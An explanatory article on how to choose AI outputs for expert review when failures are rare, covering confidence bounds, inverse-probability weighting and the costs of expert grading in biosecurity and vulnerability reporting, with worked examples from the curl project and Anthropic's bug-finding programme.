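# Choosing Which AI Outputs Experts Should Review When Failures Are Rare

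## Why is a small random sample not enough when failures are rare?

Sampling for expert review means choosing a few AI outputs from a large set for qualified people to read, then using their judgements to estimate how often the system fails. It is needed because a model can write far more outputs, such as answers to questions about pathogens or patches to a codebase, than specialists can check. Picking outputs at random and reporting the share that are bad works when failures are common. But when one output in a thousand is bad, a random sample of a few hundred will usually contain no failures, and the people running the review will learn very little from a lot of expensive reading.

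### Why an expert has to read the output

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Some programs have an easy one, such as checking that a sorting routine's output is in order. Many others have no available oracle, which is known as the *oracle problem*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) classified 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and put only 56 in the category for work on the lack of an automatic oracle. Without one, a person has to check the outputs by hand, and Barr and colleagues treat the amount of labour this takes as a separate problem.

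There is usually no automatic way to tell whether open-ended text from a language model is correct. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) describes checks that compare a single output with a fixed criterion, such as string equality, but these suit predictable outputs like numbers. Other checks it describes run the same input many times and combine the verdicts, for instance by majority vote. However, agreement between runs is poor evidence of correctness. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that small language models repeatedly made the same arithmetic mistake on the same input.

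When someone deliberately puts an error into an answer, the label is known without review. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) gives the example of swapping a name or a number in a correct answer. If a model wrote the doubtful text itself, someone has to read it, which is the work that a test oracle (a method for deciding whether an output is correct) is meant to save. Developers can give the reading to another language model, but *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, found that the most frequently reported risks of this approach are weak oracles and hallucination. Such an *automatic grader* is cheap enough to score every output but too fallible to replace the expert's label. In some scientific work, one such label can take weeks of laboratory time, as *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) notes.

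### Why one failure in a thousand matters

OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one reply in a thousand had been a failure, users would have received more than 2.5 million failures a day. Kim and colleagues note that, over a million queries, a system that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times, and one that is right 99.999% of the time fails 10 times.

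Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. A behaviour can therefore be absent from every test and still appear in use, even if the test queries perfectly resemble the real ones.

### The terms

The *output pool* is the fixed set of generated outputs available for review. A *failure* is an output that a qualified expert would judge unacceptable under the stated criteria. An *expert label* is an expert's judgement of whether one output is acceptable under those criteria. The *review budget* is the number of labels or expert hours the money will buy.

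The *failure rate*, written *p*, is the share of outputs that are failures. It depends on whether one counts prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, re-examined the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt. The card therefore gives the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, about 1.2%, but readers cannot use it to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

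An *estimator* is a rule for turning labels into a guess at the failure rate. In uniform random sampling, every output has the same chance of review, and the usual estimator is the number of failures found divided by the number of outputs reviewed. We judge an estimator by the estimates it would give if we repeated the sampling many times from the same pool. *Bias* is the gap between the average of those estimates and the true rate. *Variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, and is easier to read because it has the same units as the rate.

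*Mean squared error* (MSE) is variance plus the square of the bias. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses it to rank sampling designs that use the same number of labels. A uniform random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but Kossen and colleagues point out that its variance can still be high when few items are labelled relative to the size of the pool, so the estimate from any single sample may be far from the true value.

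A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the 4 failing prompts in 328, Kaur gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Even with four failures in the sample, the top of that range is more than nine times the bottom.

### One hundred failures among 100,000 outputs

Suppose a system has produced 100,000 outputs and 100 of them are failures, a rate of 0.1%, but nobody knows this yet. The review budget covers 500 expert labels. An automatic grader has sorted the outputs into 1,000 flagged (80 failures), 9,000 doubtful (18 failures) and 90,000 cleared (2 failures).

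The reviewers ignore the grader and draw 500 outputs uniformly at random. Since the true failure rate is 0.1%, they will find 0.5 failures on average. No single sample of 500 can give an estimate of exactly 0.1%, because the reviewers can't find half a failure. There is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that they find no failures and estimate a rate of zero. There is about a 30% chance that they find one and estimate 0.2%, double the true rate, and about a 9% chance that they find two or more and estimate at least 0.4%.

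The standard error follows from the fact that each label is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. One such label has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* of them divides the variance by *n*:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.001 × 0.999/500) ≈ 0.0014

That is 0.14 percentage points, on a rate of 0.1%. Dividing the standard error by *p* gives the relative error, √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). For small *p* the factor 1 − *p* is nearly 1, which leaves

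relative error ≈ 1/√(*np*)

The quantity *np* is the expected number of failures found, and the number of outputs reviewed affects precision only by changing how many failures reviewers find. An expected count of half a failure gives a relative error of 141%. Four failures give 50% and need 4,000 reviews. A hundred failures give 10%, which by this formula needs 100,000 reviews, the size of the whole pool, although 50,000 would be enough when drawing without repeats from a finite pool. Kim and colleagues do the same calculation for a failure rate of one in 100,000 and find that a standard error one-tenth of that rate requires ten million samples.

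Small random samples also give imprecise estimates when failures are less extremely rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested one dataset of 342,035 records in which a classifier resembling those used in deployment gets 0.44% wrong. A random sample of 500 records would contain about two errors, so the estimated error rate would have a relative error of about 67%.

In the example, the uniform sample of 500 reviews gives a higher mean squared error (MSE) than always estimating a failure rate of zero without reading anything. The zero estimate has no variance and a bias of 0.1 percentage points, so its MSE is 0.001², or one in a million. The MSE of the 500 reviews is two in a million, and it takes about 1,000 reviews to match the zero estimate. Nobody should accept the zero estimate, which would be the same if half the pool were failures, but the comparison shows how little information there is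 in a sample expected to contain half a failure on average.

In a uniform random sample, reviewers put most of their effort into outputs the grader cleared. Of 500 sampled outputs, about 450 are cleared, and reviewers can expect to find 0.01 failures among them. About five are flagged, and those five account for 0.4 of the 0.5 failures expected in the whole sample.

### The rule of three

A textbook interval is the estimated rate plus or minus about two standard errors, which are calculated using the estimated rate for *p*. If the reviewers found no failures, the estimated rate and standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the true rate may be higher. Surgeons faced the same problem in the 1990s, when some reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering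 and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication missing from a series may still happen, and gave a simple formula for the highest rate consistent with the series.

The derivation takes three lines. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* random reviews with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Find the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

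upper 95% limit ≈ 3/*n*

When a random sample of *n* outputs contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this formula for *n* above 30. Kaur applies the exact version to AI tests and finds that no harmful output in 520 prompts supports a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. In the example, 500 reviews with no failures support a limit of 0.6%, which is consistent with 600 failures in the pool, although there are only 100.

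Turning the formula round gives the number of reviews, all of them clean, that a given limit requires. The exact counts below are Kaur's.

| Limit to support | Reviews by the rule of three | Exact count | Chance that 500 reviews find nothing if the true rate equals the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 299 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 61% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The budget of 500 reviews is enough for the top row, but the middle row needs six times as many and the bottom row 600 times as many. The bottom row requires more outputs than the pool contains because it concerns the failure rate in use, across outputs the system has yet to write. Within the pool of 100,000, a rate of 0.001% means one failure, and reviewers would have to read 95,000 outputs to be 95% sure of catching it.

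These counts are also optimistic because they assume that the sample contains no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no failures in 2,995 reviews. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance rises to 74%. Anyone planning to demonstrate a limit therefore needs either a system whose failure rate is several times lower than the limit or a larger sample that allows for a few failures.

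The lower end of the interval doesn't help either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method based on exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is zero when the sample contains no failures, and if the true failure rate is small, it takes a very large sample to get a lower limit above zero. A sample with no failures is therefore consistent with any failure rate from zero to nearly 3/*n*.

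All of this assumes independent random draws from the outputs that the claim is about. Random selection from a pool doesn't meet that assumption when the pool was built from a few prompt templates and the claim is about use in general. Kaur gives the usual correction for similar prompts. If they come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9, so 2,995 reviews carry roughly as much information as 1,600 independent ones. Such corrections don't help when the pool poorly resembles real use. Kaur compared two widely cited sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found about a third as much similarity between the sets and the queries as within the sets. The queries were only ordinary traffic, so the adversarial sets might still resemble real attacks.

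### Three purposes that need different samples

A random sample of 500 reviews is far too small to estimate the failure rate, as the 141% relative error shows, though it may be enough for other purposes. A good estimate requires dozens of failures in the sample, and every output in the pool must have had a known, nonzero chance of being reviewed.

Showing that the rate is *below a limit* can take far fewer labels than estimating it, if the limit is generous. Suppose the team in the example only has to show that fewer than 1% of outputs are failures. The upper limit is 0.6% with no failures in 500 and about 0.95% with one, so either result is enough, and there is a 91% chance of getting one or the other. The same 500 labels are too few to tell whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.3%, but they will very probably rule out 1%. Kaur makes a related distinction between bounding one model's rate and comparing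 two models. At a rate of 1%, 299 prompts with no failures support the bound, but an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Finding failures in order to fix them is a separate task, and a random sample is close to useless for it when failures are rare. Jones and colleagues want developers to discover and patch such failures before a large deployment. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that make a language model produce examples of a chosen rare behaviour, scores the methods on how realistic the examples are, how well they cover the forms the behaviour takes, and what they cost. The failure rate is not part of the score. Kaur argues that one reproducible example shows that the system is capable of the failure, a question that no clean run can settle.

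If the team in the example wants failures to fix, it should spend all 500 reviews on flagged outputs, where it will find about 40 failures, compared with an average of half a failure in the uniform sample. But the 8% failure rate among those reviews far overstates the true rate of 0.1%. Kossen and colleagues warn of the same bias in testing classifiers, where items chosen because the model is unsure of them are harder than average and so have a higher error rate. Reviewing only flagged outputs also limits the team to failures that the grader can recognise, so it will miss another 20 among the doubtful and cleared outputs.

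## What does an expert review cost in biosecurity and code security?

The 500 reviews in the example could take one person anywhere from about a week to more than three years, depending on the outputs. Someone with a checklist can mark an answer about biology in around five minutes, while a report of a security flaw in widely used software can take three or four people up to three hours each. Few people in either field can do the work, so a team may run out of reviewers' time before money.

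### Grading answers about biology

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two studies of grading in biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well 11 language models could write instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone might use to make stand-ins for biological threats. They built an automatic grader because marking by specialists is often expensive and slow. Early checks suggested that the grader matched human experts, but the researchers called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

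*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic graders with expert marks on 48 long answers from that earlier work. Each question had its own checklist of 1 to 22 points. Three biologists with doctorates each graded every answer, and their average grade counted as the correct score, so 48 expert labels took 144 readings.

The same study used logs of AI agents that had tried to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's programming interface. Seven models made ten attempts each, and a log could run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Three doctoral biologists split the logs between them, so each log had only one grader. This took a third of the readings needed for all three to grade every log, but it meant the study couldn't measure how often they would have disagreed about the same log.

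Dev and colleagues report no hours or pay for the biologists, but they report both for three research assistants, none of whom had gone beyond introductory college biology. Each assistant marked all 48 answers in about four hours at $60 an hour, or five minutes and $5 an answer. The best automatic grader, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marked the same answers in 16 seconds for about $0.16, making it 1,500 times cheaper and 900 times faster than one assistant. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders.

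At those prices, grading all 100,000 outputs in the example would cost about $330 with an automatic grader and $500,000 with research assistants. Neither figure includes the cost of the expert marks that Dev and colleagues needed to measure the accuracy of both kinds of grader. Doctoral biologists would probably charge more than $60 an hour, though they might work faster, so $5 is only a rough guide to the price of an expert label.

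A larger exercise, described in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), used 15 specialists to review 942 answers that a language model gave to questions about bacterial weapons. The answers were too long and open-ended to mark automatically. Each specialist rated about 200 to 400 of them for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept the answer. That is 3,000 to 6,000 readings in all, or roughly three to six per answer. Even at the research assistants' pace of five minutes per answer, each specialist would have needed 17 to 33 hours.

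Ackerman and colleagues needed specialists from several fields to assess both the science and the practical side, because a good microbiologist may not know whether a plan for avoiding detection would work. Some of the specialists had PhD-level training in microbiology or a related science, some knew about defence against biological weapons, and some knew how states and terrorists run covert operations.

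Sensitive content narrows the choice of reviewers further. Dev and colleagues kept the biology questions, answers and checklists private because someone could misuse them. They calculated that crowd workers would have charged about $16 an hour, which would still make the automatic grader 400 times cheaper, but a team can't safely post such material on an open platform. The reviewers have to be people the team trusts, and the research assistants in the pilot came from the institution's own staff. Ackerman and colleagues made their question set less dangerous by leaving out model answers. Reviewers therefore have no answer key and need to know the subject well enough to judge each answer themselves.

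### Checking reports of security flaws

Anthropic uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. The models produce *candidates*, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet, and six outside security firms review some of them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

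Each finding takes considerable work to review. A reviewer reproduces the problem, then decides whether it is a real bug and how severe it is. If it is real, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, the reviewer also checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the people who maintain the program. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. This saves the firms' time but leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

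Here the experts review the model's reports, so a failure is a report that describes no real flaw or gets the severity wrong. Such failures are not very rare, since the firms rejected 5.8% of the findings they reviewed. A random sample of 500 of those findings would contain about 29 rejected ones, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of about 18%, compared with 141% in the example. The programme is therefore good evidence about how much work reviewing takes and the shortage of reviewers, but not about failures as rare as one in a thousand.

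The firms also define a real flaw fairly generously. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Maintainers can be stricter. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* that his team spent several hours on a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. One was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to compare with 6,376, and years of testing have left fewer flaws in curl than in most programs. But a security firm might have confirmed some of the findings that curl's team rejected.

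Reviewing AI-written code may well take longer than reviewing a vulnerability report, because the report directs the reviewer to a particular place, while a flaw in new code could be anywhere. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says that AI-written code and AI scanners have made it harder to tell which bugs are real and urgent, but it gives no hours or costs. Cloudflare's engineers also let a model write its own patches, and a few of these fixed the original bug but broke something else that the code depended on. Someone reviewing such a patch therefore has to test the surrounding program as well as the bug.

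### Extrapolating from the reviewed findings

In May 2026, Anthropic used the reviewed findings to predict how many serious bugs the whole set contained. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked, were high or critical. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious bugs.

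The projection assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, doubted this about the review programme as a whole. Echo argued that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample, so their accuracy might describe only the best candidates. Anthropic says that it prioritises critical and high-severity findings, but it has not published each finding's chance of being reviewed. With known chances, it could have weighted the results to correct for the selection.

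If the 1,752 reviewed findings had been drawn at random, the 62.4% would hold for all the findings to within about two percentage points, or some 120 bugs either way. Because they were not, the total number of serious bugs could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of the unreviewed findings were serious, to 5,544, if all of them were. If the unreviewed findings were serious half as often as the reviewed ones, the total would be about 2,500.

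Later figures give Echo's objection little support, though they don't settle it. If the firms had reviewed the most convincing candidates first, the share they confirmed should have fallen as they worked through the rest. Among candidates of all severities, the share rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. But Anthropic added about 15,000 candidates in the meantime, some from other models, so the firms may have been reviewing new candidates instead of the ones left over from May.

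Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned the confirmation rate on different grounds. About five months into the programme, Anthropic's public ledger of findings listed 247 as withdrawn or duplicate and 202 as fixed. This is weak evidence of false reports, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the finding repeats a known issue or was given a new entry after an edit. Duplicates still waste reviewers' time. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated its own earlier ones.

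### Disagreements about severity

On the November dashboard, Anthropic compares its models' severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88% of them. Agreement was much lower for the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical. The firms kept 170 at that level, lowered 110 to high and rated 22 lower still. Across all categories, Claude's rating was too high in about three-quarters of the disagreements.

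The 88% probably overstates how often the firms agree with the model. In May, the firms had confirmed a high or critical rating for 69% of the real flaws that Mythos Preview had placed in those categories. In the November comparison, the share is 96%. The model may have improved, but the comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports severe findings first. A finding that a firm has downgraded to medium is therefore less likely to enter the ledger and be counted as a disagreement.

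Maintainers changed more of the ratings. Garrity calculated that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Echo examined 27 published vulnerabilities and found that independent scorers and maintainers had changed 14 of the ratings, lowering 13 of them. Only one of eight critical ratings stayed critical. Help Net Security reports one case in which the model rated a flaw critical in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

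Maintainers know how people install and use their software, which a reviewer can't easily learn from the code. A team that treats the firms' ratings as expert labels will therefore count fewer failures than one that waits for the maintainers' judgement. The review criteria should specify whose judgement is final, and the budget should allow for that person's time.

### When reviewers run out of time

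Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each security report to the curl project occupied three or four members of its seven-person team for 30 minutes to three hours each. One report could therefore take 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time. About 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine.

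Here is what the published times would mean for 500 items.

| Reviewer | Time per item | Time for 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 marking biology answers | 0.3 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Research assistant marking the same answers | 5 minutes | 42 hours |
| curl's team checking security reports | 1.5 to 12 person-hours | 750 to 6,000 person-hours |

Stenberg (2026) explains in *The pressure* that by May 2026 the reports were much better but the workload had grown. The team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. A false report needs no further work once it is disproved, but for a real one Stenberg also writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared, prepares a public advisory and corresponds with the person who found it. He wanted companies to pay for more developers, but thought it was a little late for that to help in the short term.

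The curl project then announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) that nobody would handle vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. The pause went ahead, and in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Anthropic has run into the same lack of capacity later in the process. Some maintainers have asked it to send findings more slowly, and it has not yet had the capacity to report all the bugs it has confirmed.

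Teams can reduce the time per item by having software do more of the work first. Cloudflare has a second AI agent try to disprove each finding before it enters the queue. Its engineers also found they could decide much faster when a report came with a working demonstration of the flaw.

### A simple cost model

The main costs of a review fit into one formula:

total cost = *F* + *n* × (*c* + *d* × *s*)

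Here *F* is the set-up cost, *n* is the number of outputs reviewed, *c* is the cost of a first review, *d* is the share of outputs that need a second opinion, and *s* is the cost of that opinion.

Set-up includes writing the criteria, finding and briefing reviewers, arranging secure access and building a review tool. Ackerman and colleagues tried a new tool with three of their specialists, but all three ran into technical problems and switched to the older one. *F* also includes a pilot batch of labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for how many human reviews a study needs alongside automatic ratings, but using it requires a pilot to measure how well the automatic ratings predict the human ones.

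Suppose the team in the example has $55,000 and spends $10,000 on set-up. A first review takes half an hour at $150 an hour, so it costs $75. A second opinion takes an hour and costs $150, so extra readers use up the budget quickly. These prices are invented.

| Design | Cost per label | Labels for $45,000 | Failures found if all reviews go to flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | $75 | 600 | 48 |
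| One reader, with a second opinion on 10% | $90 | 500 | 40 |
| Three readers for every output | $225 | 200 | 16 |

Having three readers review each output, as RAND did for its 48 answers, gives more dependable labels but only a third as many as using one reader. A cheaper compromise is to get a second opinion only on disputed outputs, for example when the first reader is unsure or disagrees strongly with the automatic grader.

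When failures are rare, a second reader should check every output that the first reader marks as a failure. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are real failures and readers wrongly reject 1% of acceptable outputs. In a uniform sample of 500, they would report about five false failures and, on average, half a real one. The estimated failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Checking those five or six outputs again would cost less than $1,000. This would not catch failures that the first reader passed, so the team should also have someone reread a random selection of the passed outputs.

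The formula assumes that every output costs the same to review. If flagged outputs take longer than cleared ones, the team should account for that when it divides reviews between the two groups.

It also assumes that the hours are available. Each label in the middle row takes 0.6 hours on average, so 500 labels take 300 hours. If the team has only three reviewers it can trust with the material, and each can spare ten hours a week, the work will take ten weeks. If the deadline is in five weeks, they can produce only 250 labels, and half of the $45,000 will be unspent.

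## How can reviewers look mainly at suspicious outputs without distorting the failure rate?

The team in the example wants most of its 500 reviews to go to flagged outputs, because most of the failures are there. But averaging the labels from flagged outputs alone would give a failure rate of about 8%, which is 80 times the true rate, even if the experts judged every output correctly.

To estimate the failure rate correctly, the team can give more weight to failures that had a smaller chance of being reviewed. Suppose it picks 250 of the 1,000 flagged outputs at random and another 250 from the remaining 99,000. A flagged output has a one in four chance of review, so each flagged failure that reviewers find counts as four. An unflagged output has a one in 396 chance, so each unflagged failure they find counts as 396. If 80 flagged and 20 unflagged outputs are failures, reviewers will find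 on average 20 of the flagged failures, which count as 80, and 0.05 of the unflagged ones, which count as 20. The estimate therefore averages 100 failures in 100,000 outputs, which is the true rate.

The estimate is right only on average. In about 19 samples out of 20, the reviewers find no unflagged failure and estimate roughly 0.08%. In the other sample, they find one, and the estimate jumps to about 0.48%. Choosing each output's chance of selection well makes such jumps smaller.

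### Dividing each label by its chance of selection

Write *yᵢ* = 1 if output *i* is a failure and 0 if it is acceptable, and write *πᵢ* for its inclusion probability, the chance that the design selects it for review. The pool holds *N* outputs. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, divides each label by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

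estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*, summed over the reviewed outputs

Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, since each label gets a weight of 1/*πᵢ*. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines. Over repeated sampling, output *i* enters the sum in a share *πᵢ* of the samples and adds *yᵢ*/*πᵢ* each time, so

average estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *πᵢ* × (*yᵢ*/*πᵢ*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ* = *p*

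where the sums now run over the whole pool. Nothing in the proof requires the automatic grader to be any good. A useless grader makes the estimates scatter more widely, but it doesn't shift their average.

The proof fails if any output has no chance of review, because *πᵢ*/*πᵢ* is then zero divided by zero and the output never enters the sum. If the team reviews only 500 flagged outputs, each flagged output has an inclusion probability of one half. Weighting then replaces the misleading 8% with an estimate that averages 0.08%, which is the rate of flagged failures in the pool. This estimate omits the other 20 failures, and reviewing more flagged outputs won't recover them. Kim and colleagues require, for their own method, that every input that could produce a failure have a chance of selection. Nobody knows in advance which outputs will be failures, so it is safest to give every output some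 chance of review.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) notes that weighting methods require random selection with known probabilities. Taking the 500 outputs with the highest scores breaks this requirement, because all other outputs have no chance of being selected. A reviewer who swaps a dull output for a more interesting one also breaks it, because nobody can then work out the second output's chance of being selected. The team should therefore store each output's probability when it draws the sample.

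The formula is slightly different when the team draws outputs one at a time and puts each back before the next draw. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that any one draw selects output *i*, so that the *qᵢ* add up to one. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, averages over the *n* draws:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *yᵢ*/(*N* × *qᵢ*)

The weight 1/(*N* × *qᵢ*) is the uniform chance, 1/*N*, divided by the chance the team used, *qᵢ*. An output drawn at ten times the uniform chance therefore gets a weight of one tenth. Some outputs will be drawn twice, and the team then counts the label twice but pays the expert only once. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, likewise charged their budgets only for the first label on each item.

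### Which chances give the most precise estimate?

*Importance sampling* means drawing items from a proposal distribution, here the probabilities *qᵢ*, and weighting the results to represent the distribution of interest. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) applied it to a pool of unlabelled items to measure a model's error with as few labels as possible. The estimate is unbiased under any proposal that gives every output a chance of being drawn, so proposals can be compared by the variance of their estimates.

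A team that already knew the labels could reduce the variance to zero. It would draw only from the 100 failures, each with a chance of 1/100, and every draw would contribute 1/(100,000 × 0.01) = 0.001, exactly the true rate. More generally, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* that sampling in proportion to each item's true *loss* (a number for how bad an output is, here *yᵢ*) returns the pool average exactly. In *Active Testing*, Kossen and colleagues confirmed this on a classifier of clothing photographs by giving the sampler the true losses. They also drew the images that the classifier was least sure of and averaged the losses without weights, which clearly overstated the error.

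Without the labels, the team has to work from a guess about each output. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that output *i* is a failure, given everything the team knows before the review. Each draw contributes *yᵢ*/(*N* × *qᵢ*), and the average of its square is Σ *yᵢ*/(*N*² × *qᵢ*), since *yᵢ*² = *yᵢ* for a label that is 0 or 1. Replacing the unknown *yᵢ* by *pᵢ* gives the expected variance:

variance = (1/*n*) × [Σ *pᵢ*/(*N*² × *qᵢ*) − *p*²]

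Only the sum Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* depends on the proposal. (If the labels are fixed but unknown, the last term changes slightly, but it still doesn't involve *qᵢ*.) The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality sets a floor under the sum:

(Σ √*pᵢ*)² = (Σ √(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) × √*qᵢ*)² ≤ (Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) × (Σ *qᵢ*) = Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*

The two sides are equal when *qᵢ* is proportional to √*pᵢ*, so the best proposal for a yes-or-no label is this *square-root rule*. An output that is 100 times as likely to fail as another should get 10 times the chance of review.

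The rule is a special case of a result used in several fields. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the best proposal is proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss. When the loss is 0 or 1, the expected squared loss is *pᵢ*. *Importance sampling based active learning for parametric seismic fragility curve estimation* (2021) derives the same form for structures that may fail in an earthquake of a given strength.

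In the example, *pᵢ* is 0.08 for flagged outputs, 0.002 for doubtful ones and about 0.00002 for cleared ones. The comparison below uses 500 draws for each of three proposals.

| Chance of selection | Expected draws: flagged / doubtful / cleared | Weight of a cleared failure | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 / 45 / 450 | 1 | 0.141 |
| Proportional to *pᵢ* | 400 / 90 / 10 | 45 | 0.141 |
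| Proportional to √*pᵢ* | 127 / 181 / 191 | 2.4 | 0.049 |

The square-root rule cuts the variance of the estimated failure rate by a factor of 8.2, so 500 reviews give about the same precision as 4,100 chosen uniformly at random. The relative error falls from 141% to 49%, which is still large. Reviewers can expect to find about ten failures, nearly all of them among the flagged outputs.

These figures assume the team already knows the three failure rates, which it is trying to find out. In practice it would estimate them from the grader's scores or a pilot. Wrong values of *pᵢ* leave the estimate unbiased but raise its variance, sometimes above that of a uniform sample.

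### Why sampling in proportion to expected loss can disappoint

A more common rule is to draw each item in proportion to its expected loss, which for a yes-or-no label means in proportion to *pᵢ*. In the table, this rule is no better than a uniform sample, although Kossen and colleagues call it the best an unbiased method can do and Kim and colleagues describe it as the proposal with the lowest variance.

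As in the example, the proportional rule and uniform sampling have exactly the same expected variance whenever every output has some chance of being a failure, however well the grader separates good outputs from bad. Under the proportional rule, *qᵢ* = *pᵢ*/(*N* × *p*), so every term *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* equals *N* × *p* and the sum is *N*² × *p*. Under uniform sampling, *qᵢ* = 1/*N*, and the sum is also *N*² × *p*.

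Despite this equality, the errors arise in very different ways. With the proportional rule, about five samples in six contain no doubtful or cleared failures and give an estimate near 0.08%, which is closer to the true rate than any uniform sample of 500 can get. But about one sample in 4,500 contains a cleared failure with a weight of 45, which adds nine percentage points to the estimate. These rare samples account for 90% of the variance. A team that cares about the typical error might still prefer the proportional rule to a uniform sample, but would have little reason to prefer it to the square-root rule.

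The proportional rule comes from problems where each draw gives more information than a yes or no. *Importance Sampling Enhanced with the COS Method for the Portfolio Risk Allocation* (2026) estimates the chance of a large loss on a portfolio of loans. The method can compute the probability of that loss for any given state of the economy, and it averages these probabilities. Sampling in proportion to them gives an estimate with zero variance. An expert who reads an output reports only whether it failed, which adds randomness that the proportional rule doesn't account for.

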